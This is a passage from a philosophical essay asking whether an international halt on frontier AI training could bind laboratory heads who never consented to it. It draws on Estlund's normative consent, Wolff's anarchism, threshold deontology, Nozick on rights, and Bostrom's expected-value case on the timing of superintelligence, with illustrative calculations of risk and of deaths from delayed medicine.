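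The attendant's authority extends to some mistaken orders. Suppose she orders Joe to fetch the bandages, and he correctly thinks it would be wiser to secure the drinking water first. Estlund says that Joe should fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high. If Joe had to follow her only when she was right, she would be leading him without having authority over him. Normative consent could therefore support ordering the laboratory head to keep complying with a limit that the head correctly thinks is mistaken, which is the order hardest to justify with the earlier arguments.

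This applies to a halt only if she would be wrong to refuse it. In his *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund explains why a citizen of a democracy that tends to decide well would be wrong to refuse its authority. Some people obey laws they dislike because they think the law binds them. If nobody thought so, more people would break laws they judged mistaken. Estlund calls the resulting shortfall a *compliance gap*, and cites an official estimate that Americans evaded $353 billion in tax in 2001. He conjectures that people would have a duty to help close the gap by promising to obey, since such promises reassure others. The case for this duty is stronger for a halt than for taxation, because one laboratory training in secret could lead its rivals to resume racing, whereas one tax evader makes no visible difference to public services.

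Applied to the laboratory head, Estlund's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If she validly agreed to the halt, the halting body would have authority over her.
2. If it is wrong for her to refuse, her refusal is void and leaves her under the same authority as if she had agreed.
3. If nobody has asked her, the fact that she has not agreed protects her only if a refusal would have protected her.
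4. It would be wrong for her to refuse.
5. Therefore the halting body has authority over her.

Estlund defends some premises of his theory only as provisional leaps, which philosophers may reasonably make to see whether a theory is worth developing. The fourth step also needs more support for a halt than for a democracy's ordinary laws. China would help to lead the draft treaty's Executive Council, and Estlund's argument about democracy could not put a Chinese developer under the treaty's authority. A defender of the halt would have to show that the developer, like Joe, ought to accept direction because of the danger itself.

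### Whether a void refusal can bind her

The laboratory head could object that nobody asked her, whereas Joe at least had a chance to agree. Estlund answers that being asked would not have given her a real choice, because she would have come under the authority either way. That seems right if her refusal would certainly have been void. But officials often cannot tell whether a refusal would be wrong until they have heard the reasons for it. If they consult her, she might show them that the limit is too strict or that their inspectors leak secrets. Asking her can therefore matter even when her answer will not decide whether she is under the authority.

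A different objection is that people's refusals often count even when they are wrong to refuse. Estlund accepts this for sexual contact, where a wrongful refusal still forbids the other person to go ahead, and for a man who refuses to lend his car to a friend who has often lent him hers. But he thinks a roommate who always objects to the stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it. He admits he doesn't know exactly where to draw the line. He suggests it may matter that treating a person's refusal of authority as void gives her only a duty to obey, and doesn't permit anyone to touch her or take her property.

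Estlund's critic William Edmundson describes a rich man who wrongly refuses to give a destitute person a $5 note. Edmundson suggests that if wrongful refusals are void, it should at least seem justifiable to treat the rich man as having given the money away. Estlund replies that normative consent doesn't have this result, because it never permits anyone to take anything.

Applied to a halt, this reply would, oddly, give the halting body a power to impose duties without a liberty to coerce. The head of a laboratory would have a duty to let the inspectors in, but the fact that her refusal was void would not by itself permit them to break down the door. They would need a separate justification, such as the defence of other people. Together the two arguments might support more of the halt than either does alone, since officials could appeal to the defence of others to stop a dangerous run by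 force, but would still need developers to have a duty to report their chips honestly.

Duties may not always matter less to people than interference does. A developer who has to abandon a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars loses far more than a neighbour whose lawn somebody crosses without permission. Even if the neighbour is wrong to refuse permission, others usually still may not cross the lawn, so Estlund needs to explain why the developer's wrongful refusal does not protect the training run. He could point to the number of people in danger, but then the danger seems to explain why the refusal doesn't count, and not the contrast between duties and interference.

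In *Normative Consent Is Not Consent*, the philosopher Neil Manson objects to step 2 because a void refusal normally leaves things as they were. If a gunman forces a woman to refuse a contract, nobody thinks that she has signed it. Estlund can reply that her refusal is void because it was not really hers, whereas Joe's is void because he ought to have agreed, which is at least some reason to treat him as if he had. But Estlund then has to admit that refusals can be void in two very different ways.

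Manson also argues that consent does nothing in the example of the plane. If Joe has to obey, he had that duty from the start and was mistaken in thinking he could refuse it. Frank, in *Against Normative Consent*, turns this into a dilemma by arguing that a duty to consent is either unnecessary or leaves a choice about what to consent to. If someone has a duty to promise not to kill people for pleasure, the promise adds nothing, because she already has a duty not to kill them. A man who owes his neighbours the loan of one of his tools each month has to agree to lend something, but he can choose which tool. If the laboratory head already has a duty to obey the halting body, her consent is unnecessary. If she has only a duty to reduce the danger, she may do it in some other way, perhaps by joining a voluntary pact.

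Estlund replies to this kind of objection that people can ask whether they ought to accept a *new* authority even when none exists yet. If a driver asks a passenger to follow reasonable requests about looking after the car, the passenger would be wrong to refuse, even if the driver had no authority until then. Estlund adds that a task can be important without giving anyone a duty to take orders. The builders of a temple to the true god could not command passers-by to help, even if the temple had enormous value, but people who come upon a drowning man may well have to follow someone who can organise his rescue. Estlund explains the difference by whether it would be wrong to refuse to accept the authority.

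The bandages example answers Frank better. Joe's duty to help the injured does not by itself require him to carry out a slightly mistaken order. If he accepts the attendant's direction, he must carry out such orders too, because passengers who stop to dispute each one will save fewer people. Accepting her authority therefore adds to his original duty, so his acceptance is not superfluous. Frank could answer that Joe has a duty to follow her, mistakes included, from the moment that following her is the best way to help. Who is right matters little for developers, because if Joe has the duty directly, consent theory is still wrong about him.

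Frank's point about choice is more damaging to the case for a halt. After a crash there is usually one attendant and no time to set up another scheme. Several schemes for limiting AI may compete, however, and Simmons's Amnesty example suggests that a developer may choose among them. Refusing a particular halt might therefore become wrong only after enough laboratories have accepted it, because the developer could then no longer reassure them by keeping to a different limit.

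Even if someone is bound by the halt because her refusal is void, she differs in some respects from someone who agreed to it. Estlund accepts that gratitude can be appropriate towards a person who consents but not towards one who comes under authority without consenting. It also seems unfair to accuse her of breaking her word if she violates the halt. Rivals who signed the limit owe one another the honesty expected of people who have exchanged promises, but officials can accuse her only of failing in a duty that they say she had.

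### Developers who think the danger small

Joe's case is easy because he can see the injured. But the laboratory head has read the warnings and tested her model, and she sincerely thinks the danger is small. Whether her refusal is wrong, and therefore void, depends on what makes a refusal wrong. If only her own beliefs matter, a developer could escape authority by being complacent, which is no better than Joe escaping it by being despicable. If only the facts matter, her refusal might be void even though nobody could have shown her that it was, and neither she nor the officials could be sure whether she had to obey.

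It seems fairer to judge someone who refuses a halt by the evidence she has or could reasonably get. Some sincere refusals would then be wrong, particularly if she has avoided looking for evidence that might cost her money. The halting body could also change her position by sharing its findings. Until it does, she may have good grounds for refusing, and if so, her refusal counts on Estlund's theory as much as on Simmons's.

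The evidence includes the opinions of other people who know the field. Suppose she is 90 percent confident that the halt's critics are right and that a run like hers has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. She gives the remaining 10 percent to the view that the chance is one in 100. Her overall estimate should then be about one in 1,000 (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01), almost all of which comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. She can sincerely think the danger is small and still have to admit that she would be exposing strangers to a serious risk. The numbers are invented, and she need not give 10 percent to everyone who predicts disaster. If she did, anybody could create a duty for her by making a frightening enough claim. But she would find it hard to dismiss the worry entirely when Amodei and many other people who build these systems want governments to be able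 to slow the work.

A developer can also refuse because she distrusts the halt, even if she accepts that AI might kill people. The attendant has training, and Joe has to follow her only for an afternoon, whereas a halting body might have poor judgement, favour the companies of one country, or expect obedience for decades without letting anyone review its decisions. A developer could reasonably refuse to put herself under such a body. She would have a much weaker excuse for refusing a limited arrangement, such as keeping below a common threshold for a year while independent testers examined the evidence, provided her competitors had to do the same. If she refused that too, without a better proposal, it would be difficult to see how her confidence in her own model could justify the risk to everyone else.

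## Whether the risk of extinction overrides rights and autonomy

A developer can have good grounds for refusing a halt and still be wrong about whether her model is safe, and a serious enough error would kill everyone. Defenders of a halt can therefore argue that the risk to human survival overrides her rights and autonomy, however important these are in ordinary life.

Supporters of a halt can argue from values that anarchists and consent theorists already hold. Wolff wants people to make the final decisions about their own actions, and Simmons wants nobody to come under orders without agreeing to them. Extinction would prevent everyone now alive, and everyone who might have lived later, from deciding or agreeing to anything. Governments could lift a halt that proved unnecessary, but nobody would be left to correct a training run that killed everyone. A halt could still do permanent harm,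 since people who died waiting for a new medicine would not come back.

### Rights with a threshold

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. A few allow no exceptions. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that nobody may ever intentionally kill an innocent person, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011). Most people find this hard to accept when they imagine a catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Many would consider a theory refuted if it forbade the torture even in this case.

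On the *threshold view*, rights may not be overridden for ordinary gains, but they may be when enough is at stake. If the threshold lies between two and a thousand lives, for example, it is wrong to torture someone to save two people but permissible to do so to save a thousand. Human extinction would cross the threshold if any loss would.

Even Nozick, the best-known defender of strict rights, left open in a footnote whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* criticizes him for never explaining why, apart from that possible exception, rights should always prevail over other people's welfare. Warren reads him as treating natural rights as restricted, not absolute.

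Some threshold theorists set one fixed line for every kind of wrong. Others use a sliding scale, so that it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than on a baby. The sliding scale suits a halt better because a halt would involve different kinds of measures. Interrupting a computation is a fairly minor wrong, if it is one at all. Forbidding a scientist to publish for decades is more serious, and bombing a data centre with a night guard inside is much worse. The same small cut in risk might justify the first measure but not the last.

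Threshold theorists struggle to say why rights should give way at 1,000 lives and not at 900 or 2,000. A fixed threshold can also have perverse results. If it were 1,000 and 999 people were in danger, a rescuer could gain permission to kill an innocent person by putting one more person in danger, since he would then be saving 1,000. Similarly, a government that wanted the right to stop AI development might let it become more dangerous first. If the threshold is a sliding scale, the view may become a kind of consequentialism (the theory that people should do whatever has the best results) that gives extra weight to harms that a person's own actions cause.

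Preventing eight billion deaths would justify overriding rights, even if we don't know exactly how many deaths it takes to justify doing so. But a halt would remove only a risk of those deaths, and if that risk is small, it is again unclear whether overriding rights is justified.

Other deontologists refuse to give any rule for catastrophes. Elizabeth Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider breaking a moral rule to avert one, and Bernard Williams thought such horrors lie beyond morality, so people simply act. Neither attitude would help anyone drafting a treaty, because a halt that lasted decades, with reports due every 90 days, would be a planned institution whose administrators would need reasons they could give in advance.

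### Violating rights to protect them

Nozick denied that preventing many violations justifies committing one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, who is innocent. Nozick held that A may not kill B, because B would not be inviolable if others could use him to reduce the total number of killings. He argued that people are inviolable because each has only one life to lead. If A kills B, then X, Y and Z gain and B loses, and no larger person made up of all four gains overall.

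Nozick's view of rights counts against defending a halt by arguing that extinction would destroy far more autonomy than a halt would. He treats each person's rights as limits on what others may do to increase any total, including the total amount of autonomy.

But this point does little to protect a reckless laboratory, which is more like W than like B. Nozick allows people to stop activities that endanger them. The point does protect those in B's position, who are the chip supplier with harmless customers, the owner of a few processors and the scientist whose research is safe. To justify coercing them, a defender of the halt needs the threshold view, or at least an argument from rescue like Huemer's lifeboat.

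Nozick's defenders also have to explain why a right should still prevail as the consequences of respecting it get worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they need something like Raz's exclusionary reasons, so that a right rules the good results of violating it out of consideration rather than outweighing them. This is a problem for an anarchist who thinks it irrational to let an order exclude reasons, since he would be letting a right do the same. It also makes the threshold view look less arbitrary, because Raz's exclusions cover only certain reasons, and a right could likewise exclude ordinary gains without excluding human survival.

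### Why high stakes do not put anyone in charge

Anarchists and consent theorists can accept the threshold view and still reject a duty to obey. If eight billion lives outweigh a developer's rights, officials may do things to her that would otherwise be wrong, but it does not follow that she must obey them. The danger gives her a very strong reason to stop her training run, but she would have that reason even if nobody had ordered her to stop. A duty to obey would come from the order itself.

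An emergency may permit officials to issue orders and enforce them without giving them the power to put people under an obligation to obey. Suppose a bank will release ransom money only with the signature of the hostage's uncle, and nobody can reach him. The hostage's sister may be right to forge it, but the uncle would not owe the bank the money, because she has no power to bind him by signing his name.

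According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes and David Hume argued that a government is generally legitimate, or that people generally have a duty to obey its laws, as long as it secures enough peace and public benefit. A body that prevented extinction would surely provide enough benefit. But Hume's argument depends on how much people's compliance matters to producing the benefit. It works best for a government that already keeps order, and it gives much less support to a new council competing with other proposals for limiting AI.

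Defenders of a halt can apply the threshold view not only to rights but also to *prerogatives*, which are permissions to do less than would be best, such as keeping one's savings when strangers need the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that prerogatives also give way when using them would have awful consequences. The freedom to decline another person's direction looks like a prerogative. Ordinarily the laboratory head may refuse orders from somebody who would decide better than she would. But if her refusal would probably lead to millions of deaths and nothing else would prevent them, she may have to accept the orders.

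Estlund reaches a similar conclusion through normative consent, but this argument does not require anyone to treat the laboratory head as if she had agreed. The resulting duty is still narrower than the authority governments claim. It covers only orders that she could not ignore without putting lives at risk, it ends when the danger does, and she owes it to the people in danger rather than to the officials.

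### An absolute duty or a weighty one

Wolff objects to deference itself, so he has to say whether the duty to decide for oneself is absolute or whether other duties can outweigh it. The risk of extinction makes both answers awkward for him.

*Strange anarchy*, Baugh's thesis on Wolff, reconstructs Wolff's argument as resting on an overriding obligation to be autonomous. If nothing can outweigh that obligation, it forbids a developer to defer to others even when deferring is the only way she will avoid killing everyone. Kant accepted harsh results of this kind, but an absolute duty not to kill at least protects other people, whereas a duty to make every final decision oneself mainly protects the person deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find some deontological theories narcissistic because they seem to let people keep their own conduct moral while the world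 gets much worse. This criticism seems fair when applied to a developer who lets billions of people die to keep her judgement independent.

The alternative is that other duties can outweigh autonomy. *A Critique of Pure Anarchism* (2020) notes that Wolff describes people as only *normally* obliged to remain autonomous, which suggests exceptions, as do his remarks about trusting a doctor. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, Wolff (1970) also describes partial surrenders, such as deferring on one type of question, for a fixed period, or on everything except certain acts such as killing. A developer could defer to a halting body for five years on which training runs are too dangerous, and keep her own judgement about everything else. If illness can be a good enough reason to give up some autonomy, human survival is a better one. But then a responsible person can sometimes let an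 order settle what she does, and Wolff can no longer claim that authority and morality always conflict.

Wolff can reply that the developer might be right to defer, as a patient does, even though nobody has a right to her deference. He grants that a person may be right to comply when the evil consequences of defiance "far outweigh the indignity of submission", but he insists that this does not settle whether the government has a right to command. This reply preserves Wolff's denial of a right to rule, but not his stronger claim that a responsible person must always judge each command for herself.

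### A developer who is confident and wrong

A laboratory head could do everything Wolff asks and still badly underestimate the risk of her training run. She might study the evidence, consult the critics, examine her motives, allow for the possibility that she is mistaken, and conclude that the run has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. Based on the combined evidence from all laboratories, most of which she cannot see, the chance might be one in 100. Wolff accepts that people may take full responsibility for their actions and still act wrongly, so on his view she would not have neglected her duty.

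The researcher's own reasoning will not lead her to stop. With about 8.3 billion people alive, her estimate of the risk implies roughly eight expected deaths, and if she thinks her research could save 1,000 lives, she may believe she has a duty to continue. Wolff would follow the captain of a sinking ship because disobeying would cause harm, but that reason applies to her only if she expects her disobedience to cause some further harm. Otherwise, she will stop only if she is forced to, or if she has already decided to let another body settle such questions.

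Wolff could answer that officials may also be confident and wrong, and that if everyone deferred to them, everyone would make the same mistake. This worry is serious when officials order developers to continue, but less so when they order them to stop, because a developer who defers to prohibitions can still cancel a run that officials allow.

Suppose five laboratories are each about to start a dangerous run, and each head has a 20 percent chance of wrongly thinking hers safe. If they judge independently and nobody defers, the chance that at least one run goes ahead is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). Now suppose they still cancel any run they think dangerous, but also obey a body that can prohibit the runs and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing them. The chance falls to about 7 percent (0.1 × 0.67). These figures are invented, and the body would help less if it tended to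 make the same mistakes as the laboratories. It would also stop some harmless runs. But the example shows why deferring only to prohibitions can be safer than either judging independently or obeying the body in everything.

### Expected deaths and tiny risks

The number of lives a halt might save depends on how much it reduces the risk. If the world has 8.3 billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point averts 83 million expected deaths. Cutting it by one in a million averts 8,300. These illustrative figures leave out people who might be born later. Counting them could make the benefit of even a much smaller cut look enormous.

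Stakes alone cannot give anyone authority. Suppose people had a duty to obey anybody whose order would avert at least 1,000 expected deaths. A stranger with no expertise could then write to the laboratory head, allege a one-in-a-million chance that her next run will kill everyone, and order her to cancel it. That chance amounts to 8,300 expected deaths, and she could hardly prove that it is smaller. A second stranger could allege the same chance that cancelling would kill everyone, because humanity would lack the AI it needs to survive an engineered plague, and order her to go ahead. She would then have a duty to obey two contradictory orders.

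Tiny probabilities are also a problem for a threshold meant only to justify force. In the nuclear device example, the deaths are certain unless A acts. If the threshold is set in expected deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction justifies whatever 8,300 certain deaths would justify. If only likely deaths count, a ten percent chance of extinction justifies no force at all, which seems just as wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontologists have only recently begun to ask how uncertainty affects moral constraints.

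A sensible rule would probably require both a large number of expected deaths and good evidence for the probability. A one-in-a-million estimate for an event that has never happened is usually little more than a guess, so it will rarely meet the second requirement. An estimate of one in 100 might meet it if it is backed by tests on existing models and by specialists who do not profit from the answer.

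The relevant figure is also how far a particular order reduces expected deaths. The halt as a whole would avert most of the 83 million expected deaths, so an official could not truthfully tell the owner of 20 processors that 83 million lives depended on her report.

### The human cost of a halt

A halt would also lead to deaths if it delayed medical advances. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that forgoing it is dangerous too. He estimates that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year.

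Suppose a year's halt delayed treatments that would have prevented 600,000 deaths, about one percent of the number worldwide each year. The halt would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.007 percentage points, or one in 14,000 (600,000 ÷ 8.3 billion people alive today). The one percent is invented, and the result changes in proportion to it.

| Deaths that the delayed medicine would have prevented | Lives lost per year of halt | Risk cut needed to balance a one-year halt | Risk cut needed to balance a 20-year halt |
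|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.007 points | 0.14 points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.075 points | 1.5 points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.75 points | 15 points |

The last row is an extreme case in which AI would have prevented every death from the first day of the halt. Even then, a one-year halt would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one percentage point. A 20-year halt would have to cut it by more than 15 points. Someone who takes the danger seriously could therefore support a short halt and oppose a long one.

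Bostrom argues that many people alive today would benefit from developing superintelligence despite the risk of extinction. He compares it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition rather than to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching superintelligence then raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 percent (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400). If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 percent (1 − 40 ÷ 60).

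His later models account for progress in safety research, people's tendency to care more about the near future and their reluctance to bet their lives. Many of them favour some delay, and under a wide range of assumptions he finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He considers only the interests of existing people and says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. He also warns that a pause could move the work to less scrupulous countries, require totalitarian control or become permanent.

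A badly designed halt could raise the risk of extinction instead of lowering it. If a halt had a 90 percent chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point and a 10 percent chance of raising it by two, the expected cut would be 0.7 percentage points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2).

Even if Bostrom is right about people's interests, that does not entitle developers to take the gamble on everyone's behalf. A surgeon needs each heart patient's consent, even if operating on the whole ward would lengthen the patients' lives on average. Bostrom points out that people's interests differ, since the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young have more time to wait for a safer one. If the 20-year-olds in the ward would rather wait, the surgeon cannot justify operating on them by pointing out that the 85-year-olds are eager to go ahead.

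In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström takes Bostrom to be mostly in favour of accelerating AI, and calls this "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he might benefit from new medicine fairly soon, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. His reaction shows that someone who might gain according to a calculation about averages can still refuse the bet, though it does not refute the calculation.

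An 85-year-old who might die during the halt also has a complaint. Nozick would say that she has no right to have anyone invent a drug for her, because he thinks natural rights only forbid people from doing certain things to one another. But a halt would forcibly stop people who were willing to develop the drug. This wrongs them and leaves her worse off if their work endangers nobody. But if it might kill other people, her need for the drug does not entitle them to continue, just as a dying patient's need for a heart does not entitle a surgeon to take somebody else's.

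### Debts to the people who bear the cost

Even when an emergency justifies overriding someone's rights, those rights may still have some force. Someone who breaks a pharmacy window to get insulin for a dying stranger does right, but she should still pay for the window. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of understanding such cases. On one, the duty not to break windows was only a rough guide to what she should do, so it has no force once she has a better answer. On the other, the duty keeps some force, and she has to apologise or compensate the owner. The second fits the pharmacy case much better, since it explains why the owner may reasonably ask her to pay.

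In his discussion of risk, Nozick allows people to cross some of one another's boundaries without consent if they pay the victim enough to leave him no worse off. They need consent where no payment could do this, as with killing. But he also writes that a system of crossing boundaries and paying afterwards "embodies the use of persons as means". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, payment may make up for the victim's loss but does not undo the wrong of using him. Officials who coerced harmless people during a halt would therefore owe them an acknowledgement of the wrong as well as money.

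The compensation that a government owes for imposing a halt depends on whom it has stopped. It owes a developer nothing for the loss of a run that threatened strangers, as with Nozick's risky factory. A developer whose run later proves to have been safe has a better claim, even if officials had good evidence against it at the time. The strongest claims belong to people who endangered nobody, such as a supplier who had to drop harmless customers, or a researcher who could not publish safe work because it resembled dangerous work. The public gains from their restraint, so it should bear most of the cost, which will be comparatively small if the halt averts millions of expected deaths.

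Nobody can compensate patients who die waiting for a treatment. Officials can only try to reduce the number of deaths by leaving medical AI systems below the limit unrestricted, paying for more conventional research and ending the halt as soon as the evidence allows. They would also owe patients an honest estimate of how many of them were likely to die because of the delay.
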